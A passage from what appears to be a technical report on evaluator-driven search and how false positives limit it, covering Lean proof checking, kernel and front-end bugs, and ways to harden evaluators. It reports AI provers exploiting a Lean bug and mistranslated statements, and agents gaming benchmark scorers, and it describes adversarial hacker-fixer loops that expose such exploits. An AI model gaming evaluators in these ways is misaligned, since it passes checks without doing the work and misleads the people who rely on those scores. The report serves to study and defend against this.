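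MADE's search was also very small. It kept four candidates and ran for three rounds, producing at most 16 candidates per task, whereas one of the bijection runs had 200 iterations. In the best-of-n example with *b* at 0.25, true reward is still rising at 16 samples and doesn't peak until about 150. The comparison is rough because MADE revises its candidates, but on Gao's curve true reward rises early even when further optimization against the same scorer would lower it. A stronger test would run the loop for hundreds of rounds and have people, or a judge not used in the search, score the winners along the way.

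## Proof checkers and exact certificates

Some evaluators, such as proof checkers and exact certificates in mathematics, almost never accept a wrong answer, so false positives barely limit what repeated sampling can achieve.

### Checking a multiplication scheme exactly

An exact certificate is an answer in a form that a simple program can check completely. One example is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices, which uses 48 products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a weighted sum of these products. To check the method, a program multiplies out these sums and compares them with the definition of matrix multiplication.

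Strassen's method for 2 × 2 matrices shows the same check on a smaller scale. It computes the top-left entry of the result as

(a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) + a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) − (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ + (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂).

Multiplying this out gives twelve terms. Ten of them cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is the right answer.

For 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries in the result has 256 possible terms, so the program compares 4,096 coefficients. Exactly 64 of them must be 1 and the rest 0. The check has no error tolerance to exploit, so changing a single weight by a billionth would make the method fail. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions has a similar certificate. Its coordinates are whole numbers, so a program can check all 175,528 pairs without rounding, which takes about 0.62 seconds according to Liu and colleagues.

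The check doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve found the method, so a mistake in the search can't affect it. It proves that 48 multiplications are enough. Showing that 47 are too few would require a separate proof that covers every possible method, because a single example can't rule out the others.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Users usually leave some logical steps to tactics, small programs that fill in those steps but may contain bugs. Lean therefore converts the finished proof into a single detailed object, and a small program called the kernel checks that object against the rules of logic. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that users need to trust only the kernel, and that several independent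 kernels exist.

A proof checker gives no partial credit, which is why the FunSearch team excluded theorem proving. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give some. A large model outlines the proof and marks each unproved step with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A smaller model then tries to prove the steps one at a time, and Lean checks each attempt. DeepSeek used proofs assembled this way to train its prover.

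With 32 samples per problem, the trained model solved 82.4% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of formalised competition and school problems. With 8,192 samples per problem, 256 times as many, it solved 88.9%, or about 16 more problems. An evaluator with very few false positives lets a loop use a huge number of samples, but the generator still has to produce a proof.

### From a construction to a proof

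Georgiev and colleagues used three Google DeepMind systems to combine search with proof checking in a study of Kakeya sets. They worked on a grid with *q* points to a side, where *q* is prime and lines wrap around the edges. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

1. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that builds a Kakeya set for any suitable *q*. The score was the average size of the sets, relative to the grid, for many large primes.
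2. Deep Think, a reasoning system, derived a formula for the size of the sets and a written proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
3. AlphaProof, a theorem prover, turned the written proof into a Lean proof.

In three dimensions, this produced sets of *q*³/4 + 7*q*²/8 − 1/8 points for primes *q* that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *q* = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The score could confirm that the program worked only for the primes tested, while the proof covers infinitely many. The result slightly improves on an earlier one with the same two leading terms.

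The last step worked only for simple proofs that used material already in mathlib, Lean's main library. Deep Think's proof for four dimensions involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalize. The researchers also had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. They checked this proof and another for five dimensions by hand. The limit here was AlphaProof's ability to write formal proofs, not Lean's reliability.

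Newer models have made formalisation much easier. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician recalls receiving a 12-page AI-generated counterexample in July 2026. He refused to read it until someone had formalised it in Lean. Four hours later, the sender replied that a model had done so.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement means what people intended. For example, a formal specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list, like the one GenProg produced, would then have a valid proof of correctness. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

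Some of Lean's conventions make such mistakes easy. Division of whole numbers rounds down, so 1/4 equals 0 unless the user marks it as a fraction. If a problem correctly assumes that 16^(1/4) = 2, a careless translation turns this into 16⁰ = 2, or 1 = 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can then prove the required conclusion without solving the problem.

Formal benchmarks have contained exploitable statements. In a discussion on Lean's online forum, Rute and Zhu (2025) describe a miniF2F translation error that both DeepSeek and the developers of Kimina Prover, a rival system, had missed. Kimina Prover didn't solve the problem, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did, apparently by exploiting the error. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with the model, also contained statements with contradictory axioms. Rute thought these might have inflated DeepSeek's score, but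 the discussion doesn't establish by how much.

A mistranslation can also make a true statement false, so that no proof exists. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, guesses that this is the more common error in miniF2F. If so, correcting the benchmark could raise a model's score. Mistranslations matter more on hard problems, where exploiting one to get a false positive may be far easier than finding the intended proof.

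### Bugs around the checker

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also exploited a bug in Lean itself. Its developers claimed 49 solutions to PutnamBench, a set of 658 formalised problems from a university mathematics competition. The claim came into doubt in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum discussion that started on 30 April 2025 (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025). A user noticed that two proofs printed in DeepSeek's paper contained almost no mathematics. Both used "apply?", a command that searches the library for a useful theorem. If the search fails, the command inserts the "sorry" placeholder, and Lean is supposed to print a warning.

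Participants proposed several explanations, including a fault in the software that DeepSeek used to run Lean. Rute's later summary attributes the problem to the front end of Lean 4.9.0, which processes a proof before the kernel checks it. When a proof combined "apply?" with a certain change of type, Lean didn't report the placeholder and never sent the proof to the kernel. DeepSeek's evaluation harness apparently accepted a proof if Lean reported no error. Lean's developers had already fixed the bug in newer versions.

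Rute counts at least three false proofs, two for PutnamBench problems and one for a miniF2F problem. The miniF2F problem wasn't in the test set, so the 88.9% result doesn't depend on it. InfoQ (2025) quotes Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI, who relayed suggestions that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense", which goes further than the confirmed cases. PutnamBench's maintainer was still checking the full set on 5 May, and DeepSeek still claimed 49 solutions in a July version of its paper.

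Training may have encouraged the exploit. Each round of reinforcement learning scored 8,192 proofs and rewarded any that seemed to pass, so even a rare exploit could have earned a reward. But only one of the released miniF2F solutions contains "apply?", which would be surprising if training had strongly favoured it. However, Rute says that a related trick was common in the smaller version of the model.

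The kernel can have bugs too. Lean's developers fixed two serious ones within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), this bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one, but only if malicious code ran in the same process. It didn't affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

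The second bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof passed both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker. The two programs did not share a bug, but a single proof can exploit one bug in Lean and an unrelated one in the second checker, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains. A second checker therefore makes an exploit harder to build but not impossible. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

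In September, the security company Trail of Bits used a bug to make Lean mark a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug was outside Lean's kernel.

People built these 2026 examples deliberately, and reviewers quickly saw that the Collatz proof was a trick. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a wager that, within a year, a false proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

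Even a rare bug in a proof checker matters when the statement may be false. Suppose that, for a true theorem, a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts and a wrong proof that the checker accepts once in a billion. The odds that an accepted proof is correct are then 100,000 to 1. If the statement is false, no correct proof exists, so every accepted proof exploits the bug. On an open problem, nobody knows in advance whether the statement is true.

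### Few tasks have an exact check

An exact check needs a precise definition of success and a calculation or proof that settles whether a candidate meets it. Lean can check a theorem about the equations for a battery, but finding out how well those equations describe a real battery requires running one. Nor can a proof establish how well the scheduling rule for Google's data centres will work, because that depends on future workloads.

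Some mathematical goals are also hard to state formally, such as the insight researchers wanted from a bijection. Proof checking is most useful when a true theorem is valuable in itself.

### How far checked search has reached

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct, but that experts found an error in one OpenAI had been confident about.

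In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. This time it released Lean proofs of all ten, and Quartz (2026) notes that they contained no "sorry" placeholders. The DeepSeek case shows why the absence of placeholders is not enough, since the kernel must also have checked each theorem. A Lean proof also does not show that the ideas are new. Scientific American reports that mathematicians found one result less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

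In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The announcement included a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two don't match. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate differs in its formula and its argument.

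They also show with a simple example how a wrong written proof can lead to a correct Lean proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it silently corrected the factorisation.

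Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof matters mainly to people who want to understand the written argument or reuse its intermediate results, because the Lean proof doesn't verify those parts of the paper.

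The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the model attempted about 4,000 problems. That is about one family for every 11 problems, though this isn't a precise success rate because a family can contain several results and OpenAI chose what to publish.

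Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. For those with a Lean proof, reviewers mainly still need to check whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the toolchain checked the proof properly and whether the result is new. For the rest, they still need to check the proof itself.

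One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

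Outsiders have examined only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, considered seven relevant, and found only one that had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent advisory group of mathematicians advised OpenAI only on how to publish the results, and Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) says this was not an endorsement of the proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* nevertheless describes the results as confirmed by the group.

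Some of the most ambitious claims remain uncertain, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time of the release that mathematicians had not confirmed the proof. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has not released that proof, and that the committee of physicists deciding what to do with it first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

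## Repairing the evaluator and what each repair buys

Most evaluators are less reliable than a proof checker, but people can usually make them stricter. The odds formula for pass-or-fail checks shows how much this helps. Suppose a model gets a hard task right once in a thousand tries (*p* = 0.001), and the check accepts every correct answer (*t* = 1) and 2% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.02). The table shows what happens when a repair cuts *f* to 0.002, and what happens when the stricter check also rejects a fifth of the correct answers (*t* = 0.8).

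| Check | *f* | *t* | Ceiling, *p* = 0.001 | Average samples until one passes, *p* = 0.001 | Ceiling, *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 1 | 4.8% | 48 | 72.5% |
| Stricter | 0.002 | 1 | 33% | 334 | 96.3% |
| Stricter, rejects a fifth of correct answers | 0.002 | 0.8 | 29% | 357 | 95.5% |

The repair raises the ceiling on the hard task about sevenfold, and the loss of some correct answers reduces that gain only slightly. Because the ceiling depends on the ratio *t*/*f*, the new check would cancel the gain only if it rejected nine in ten correct answers. But if all the rejected answers belong to one task, the loop can no longer solve that task, even if the average loss across tasks is small.

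Stricter checks also make the search longer, since the loop needs seven times as many samples before anything passes. Even with the repaired check, the loop is wrong two times in three on the hard task. A ceiling of 90% would require *f* to be about one in 9,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a check is that good would require testing it on about 27,000 wrong answers and seeing it reject them all.

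### When two checks are better than one

Adding a second check can make *f* very small if the two checks' errors are independent. If each check accepts 2% of wrong answers, together they accept 0.04%, and the ceiling on the hard task rises to 71%.

Checks rarely make errors independently, because some wrong answers are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 98% of the model's wrong answers are obviously wrong and both checks reject them. The other 2% are subtly wrong. The first check accepts all of these and the second accepts half, so the combined rate is 1% and the ceiling is 9%. Someone who tests each check separately on random wrong answers will measure *f* at 2% and 1%. Multiplying the two gives a combined rate of 0.02% and a ceiling of 83%. This ceiling is too high because the wrong answers that pass the first check are all subtly wrong, and the second check accepts half of those,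 not 1%.

Evolutionary search makes this worse because its parents have already passed the first check, so a growing share of the new candidates may be subtly wrong. If the second check also counts towards the score, the search starts selecting candidates that exploit that check's gaps as well. The second check should therefore be judged by how often it accepts wrong candidates from this particular search that have already passed the first.

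Checks that work in different ways are more likely to catch different mistakes. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) describes a case in which AlphaEvolve had to speed up its own checker. The goal was to prove that certain problems are hard even to approximate, such as dividing the vertices of a graph into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between groups. The proofs depend on small graphs called gadgets, and larger gadgets tended to give stronger results. Scoring a gadget by brute force means considering every way of dividing its vertices, and there are about 275 billion ways to divide 19 vertices into four groups.

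The researchers therefore had AlphaEvolve rewrite the brute-force checker, and rewarded versions that could handle larger graphs in an average of one second. A checker could be fast because it was wrong, so each new one had to give the right answers on a set of artificial graphs drawn from 20 random models, and a separate language model had to judge that its code was correct. When people read the resulting programs, they found that each safeguard alone let through incorrect checkers, but the two together were enough.

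A plausible reason is that one safeguard runs the code and the other reads it. A checker that works only on the artificial graphs can pass the first, but a reader may notice its special cases. Nagda and colleagues don't report how many incorrect checkers passed each safeguard, so we can't tell how close the safeguards' errors came to being independent. The tests were also weaker at large sizes, where brute force was too slow to supply the right answers. The researchers used earlier evolved checkers instead, so a mistake in one of those could have carried over.

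### A slow check at the end

None of these risks affects the published theorems, because the researchers verified the winning gadgets with the original brute-force method after the search. The search relied throughout on the evolved checkers, which were about 10,000 times faster than brute force on the final gadgets. Among other results, the researchers proved that approximating the four-group problem to within a factor of 0.987 is NP-hard, slightly improving on the previous factor of 0.9883.

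This arrangement makes sense whenever a trusted check is fast enough to run once but too slow to run thousands of times. The fast checker took about a second for a gadget with 19 vertices, while brute force would take roughly three hours. Checking 10,000 such gadgets would take about three hours with the fast checker and about three years with brute force.

A final check can catch a bad result, but it can't correct the search that produced it. If AlphaEvolve had spent its run exploiting a flaw in the fast checker, the brute-force check would have rejected the winning gadget, and the researchers would have had to repair the fast checker and start again. If the fast checker wrongly rejects good gadgets, the final check can't reveal the error, because nobody runs it on candidates the search has discarded.

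A later paper on the same problem, *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026), replaces numerical tolerance with exact conditions. An AI system improved the gadgets and wrote both the search programs and the programs that verify their output. One verification program checks that a certificate's weights are never negative, that its probabilities form a valid distribution, and that a certain sum equals exactly 8/9. Because the same system wrote the search and verification programs, the same misunderstanding could affect both, but the verification is a short list of conditions that a mathematician can read.

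Exact checks can also reject valid shapes. An exact comparison would reject the hexagon with three tiny sides, which passed as a shape with many equal distances. But it would also reject an equilateral triangle if its coordinates had to be written as fractions, because no equilateral triangle in the plane has corners whose coordinates are all fractions. The candidate must be in a form that a computer can represent exactly, such as the whole-number coordinates of AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres. For conditions such as "these circles must not overlap", it is simpler to require a small gap between the circles that is larger than any possible rounding error.

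### Checking the output before scoring it

The easiest repair is often to check what a candidate returns. After the search for KV-cache rules produced candidates that kept every token, Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator check the output before running the benchmark. A rule that selects single tokens must now return exactly as many positions as the memory budget allows, with no repeats and none outside the text. If it doesn't, the evaluator marks it as invalid instead of giving it a low score. The check takes only a few comparisons per candidate, closes this loophole completely, and avoids spending benchmark time on broken candidates.

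The conditions are looser for rules that select tokens in blocks, because the number of tokens has to fit a whole number of blocks. Every text in a batch must have the same number of selected positions, at least one, and the positions must be distinct and within the text. A rule that kept every token could meet all of these conditions, so the protection depends on the code that chooses the blocks. It would be safer to check that the number of positions doesn't exceed the budget, rounded up to a whole block.

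### Reviewing the set-up and inspecting the winners

Output conditions cover only the failures someone thought of. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes two steps by which AlphaEvolve's interface tries to catch more of them before a run begins. Users first run their starting program and scoring function in a sandbox and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A language-model agent then compares the set-up with a list of weaknesses the AlphaEvolve team has seen before. A full run can take several days and thousands of model calls, so finding a flaw at this stage saves a lot of money.

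The study says the agent was effective at spotting common exploits, but it doesn't compare results with and without the agent. A list of known problems can't catch new ones, which may be why exploits remained frequent. The assistant that helped users write their set-ups also did some damage. One mathematician found that asking it to change a single function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

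Another approach is to inspect candidates during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system that does this. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The system excludes flagged programs from the pool of parents, so they can't pass an exploit to later generations even if they have the top score.

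Vesper was tested on one task, packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Every configuration had the same budget of 40 million tokens and ran twice. Some configurations let the agents look up the results of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Looks up earlier attempts | Best valid score without inspection | Best valid score with inspection | Programs without inspection | Programs with inspection |
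|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 452 | 338 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 742 | 568 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 110 | 101 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 90 | 87 |

In Ishibashi and colleagues' table, the stronger model's best valid score was the same with and without inspection in one comparison and lower with inspection in the other three. This doesn't support their claim that inspection improved the stronger model's results, though with two runs each, the differences may be chance. Inspection also used part of the token budget, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer programs.

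The task was probably too easy to show a benefit from removing exploits from the parent pool. The stronger model matched AlphaEvolve's published score after about a tenth of its budget, so it may have found a nearly optimal packing before exploits could displace legitimate programs. Removing exploits should matter more on problems that need a long search, but this experiment doesn't test that.

A simpler check, an upper limit on scores, would also have caught the worst exploits. Without inspection, the stronger model's highest raw score was above ten billion. The circles can't cover more area than the square, so the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers applied a similar limit after those runs by discarding every score above 3. An exploit that scored 2.7 would pass either limit, so a second agent might be worth using to catch cases like that.

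The agent flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of the stronger model's programs in the two configurations, and none of the weaker model's. The weaker model's scores without inspection were also all plausible, so it seems to have produced no large exploits. We don't know whether the agent's other judgments were right, because nobody reports how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Rejecting legitimate programs is a particular concern in a search for new ideas, because an unusual solution can look like an exploit.

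### Janus

Vesper admits a candidate to the parent pool unless an inspector objects. Janus, a system Liu and colleagues built for problems with slow tests, instead requires a candidate to pass a real evaluation before it can become a parent. Its faster evaluators can only recommend candidates for that evaluation.

1. A language model writes a new program, starting from parents that have passed a real evaluation.
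2. Several cheap evaluators predict how well it will do and whether it will be valid. They are themselves programs that a language model wrote from a description of the problem, with adjustable numbers fitted to past results.
3. The candidate waits in a pool. From time to time, Janus picks the most promising one and gives it a real evaluation, such as a full simulation.
4. Janus discards the predictions. If the real result is valid, the candidate can join the population and replace the best program so far.
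5. The result joins an archive. After each batch of new results, Janus refits the evaluators and scores the waiting candidates again. It also asks the language model for new evaluators and keeps the ones that rank the archive well.

Janus doesn't simply pick the candidate with the best prediction. It ranks them by

priority = *w*₁*vs* + *w*₂*vu* + *w*₃*n*,

where *v* is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, *s* its predicted score, *u* the uncertainty of that score, *n* how different its code is from existing programs, and the *w*s are fixed weights. Suppose the first two weights are 1 and the third is 0, and two candidates each have a 90% chance of being valid. One has a predicted score of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and the other 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.4. Their priorities are 0.855 and 0.90, so the second goes first. The test may reveal a better program than expected,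 and it will in any case teach the evaluators more.

Janus has two further features to deal with evaluators that are wrong. It gives each evaluator separate credit for each group of similar programs. The credit starts from the evaluator's performance on the archive and shifts towards its record of recommendations as that record grows, so an evaluator that keeps recommending failures in one group loses influence there. Janus also sends some candidates straight to a real evaluation without ranking them, because otherwise a good program that all the evaluators underrated would never be tested.

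Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a version of it that evolves programs but not evaluators, using three runs per task. They counted how many real evaluations Janus needed to reach 99% of this baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Baseline | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 | 61.0% |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55.0% |
| Separating light by wavelength | 48 | 40 | 16.7% |
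| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80.0% |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 82.8% |

Janus used an average of 59.1% fewer evaluations than the baseline across the five tasks. The two largest percentage reductions came from tasks where the baseline needed few evaluations, so the total number of evaluations fell by less, 55%. Janus also finished with better programs than the baseline on every task.

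Evolving the evaluators seems to account for part of the improvement. Turning it off on the wavelength task reduced the final improvement from 656% to 430%. Using a single evaluator instead of several reduced it to 341%. Choosing evaluators by how well they ranked the whole archive, instead of how well they picked out the best few programs, reduced it to 405%. The full system's results varied widely between runs on this task, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. On the network task, the same changes reduced the improvement from 6.0% to between 5.1% and 5.8%.

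These experiments show the value of good recommendations, but they don't test the value of requiring a real evaluation, because none of them removed that requirement. The argument for it is that a false positive from an approximate evaluator wastes only one real evaluation before being rejected. The protein search had no such requirement, and a frozen surrogate led it steadily towards dimmer variants. Flaws in the real evaluation, rather than in the approximate evaluators, should therefore limit what Janus can achieve. In these five tasks, the "real" evaluation was itself a simulation. If the battery simulator has a flaw, Janus can exploit it, just as the evolving soft robots exploited flaws in their simulator, and only a test on physical cells would reveal it.

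### Writing harder tests

For ordinary programs, repairing the evaluator usually means adding tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates tests automatically and produced the extended HumanEval tests used earlier to expose false positives. ChatGPT first generates difficult inputs from a correct solution. A program then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discards any that break the problem's rules. EvalPlus runs the correct solution on each remaining input to get the expected output.

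Adding tests to a coding benchmark raised the average number per problem from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drop in the share of problems solved ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. One program that failed only the new tests was supposed to return the items two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them but then stored them in a Python set, which doesn't preserve order.

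Most of the extra tests were redundant. About 16 per problem, chosen to exercise the same parts of the code and catch the same known mistakes, worked almost as well as all 764. A search loop may run its tests on thousands of candidates, so using the smaller set takes much less compute. However, a small set chosen to catch the mistakes of existing models may miss those of a new one.

EvalPlus also depends on having a correct solution. Some of HumanEval's official solutions contained errors, and tests generated from a faulty solution reject correct programs. An open problem has no known solution to generate tests from, so a test has to check properties of the answer instead.

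### Letting the tests evolve

Tests can also adapt to the candidates. In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if necessary. He also evolved the lists of numbers used to test the networks. Networks scored points for sorting lists correctly, and lists scored points when networks failed to sort them. His best network for 16 numbers took 61 steps. Without evolving the tests, his best took 65, and the best network known took 60.

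This keeps the tests difficult, but the two populations can also cycle without either improving. Suppose some sorting programs fail on repeated numbers and others fail on negative numbers. While the first kind is common, lists with repeats score well and multiply, which favours the second kind. Once the second kind takes over, every program handles repeats, so those lists score nothing and die out. Lists with negative numbers replace them, the first kind of program returns, and the cycle starts again.

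Keeping the old tests breaks this cycle. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that does this when repairing security flaws in software. One agent writes a patch, another tries to get round it, and every successful attack joins a permanent list that all later patches must withstand. The drawback is that the test set keeps growing. A sorting network with 16 inputs can also be given a complete final check, because if it correctly sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones, it will sort any list of 16 values.

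*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop of three agents to repair evaluators. The first agent tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task. If it succeeds, the second changes the evaluator to block the exploit. The third then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if this attempt passes. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

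The first agent can read the evaluator's code, although the models the evaluator will later score can't. This access is meant to make up for using a weak model. In 49 attempts on one KernelBench task, attackers without access to the code missed an exploit that attackers with access found twice.

The honest attempt has to cover the different ways of doing a task. To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the third agent with a single reference solution. The loop then blocked a legitimate way of compiling GPU code along with the real exploits. The mistake went undetected because the reference solution didn't compile its code that way.

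### Does patching converge?

If an evaluator has a fixed number of bugs, repeated repair will eventually remove them all. The KernelBench results are consistent with this. Before the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62% of its attempts to use publicly known exploits and 76% of its attempts to find its own. Afterwards both rates were 0%, although a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, had done all the repairs. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate when attacking without hints also fell, from 61% to 0%.

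KernelBench is a favourable case for this method because its tasks share one evaluator, so a repair found on one task protects all of them. The method was less effective on Terminal Bench, where agents do varied command-line tasks and each task has its own tests. Success at finding new exploits fell from 39% to 17%, and success with known ones fell from 50% to 39%.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) also finds that how well patches work depends heavily on the evaluator's design. After one round of patching, the benchmarks that held up tended to isolate the agent from the evaluator, score in a fixed way and accept only structured output. On four of these, three rounds of patching and renewed attacks removed most of the remaining exploits. Patches were easy to bypass when the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process.

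The most detailed evidence on stronger generators comes from Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved each evaluator into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the task is supposed to produce. Then GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, ran repeated rounds of attack and repair on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts.

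| Type of attempt | Original evaluator | After isolation | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Exploit, with published examples | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Exploit, after reading the evaluator | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The success rate of attackers who could read the evaluator fell at every stage the researchers measured, and honest solutions still passed nearly as often as before. Patching in rounds also worked better than making a single repair. When a model collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repaired the evaluator once, 83.3% of attacks by attackers who could read it still worked. Removing the checks that protect honest solutions lowered that figure to 72.5%, but it also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed to 83.0%.

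The remaining success rate of 63.1% is still high, and the successful exploits are unevenly spread. Attackers that read the evaluator succeeded at least once on 71.6% of tasks, and about 88% of their attempts on those tasks worked (63.1 / 71.6). Every attempt on the other tasks failed. Repair therefore seems to have made some evaluators almost completely resistant and left others nearly as exploitable as before.

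It is unclear which row best describes a search loop. Candidates usually can't read the evaluator, and nobody instructs the model to cheat, so the last exploit rate may be too high. But a loop makes thousands of attempts, and every score reveals something about the evaluator, so the rate without hints may be too low.

Other evidence suggests that repairs can fall behind. In the Vesper experiment, only the stronger model produced exploits, and KernelBench's developers report new exploits after each round of fixes. A repair loop can also stop before it has fixed every exploit. *P2Patch* points out that stopping means only that the attacker found nothing more within its budget. The loop of Zhong and colleagues declares a task safe after three failed attacks, but an exploit that works one time in three would go undetected 30% of the time.

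Both patterns can hold because an evaluator can be open to tampering and can also fail to check parts of the task. Tampering with the scoring code requires a route from the candidate to the evaluator, and isolation can close most such routes at once. Zeng and colleagues found that isolation alone cut the success rate of published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%. It barely affected attackers who had read the evaluator and could look for things the tests didn't check. An open-ended task such as setting up a server can always be done wrong in more ways than any set of tests covers. An evaluator that receives only a list of points, and can check every condition on them, has far fewer gaps to close.

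## Whether the evaluator or the model sets the limit

Repairing an evaluator helps only if the evaluator is limiting the loop. One way to check is to score the best candidate so far with both the proxy and an independent measure that the search never uses, then plot both scores against the search budget.

| As the budget grows | What limits the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | Nothing yet | Machine-learning agents on MLE-bench, after researchers repaired the evaluation |
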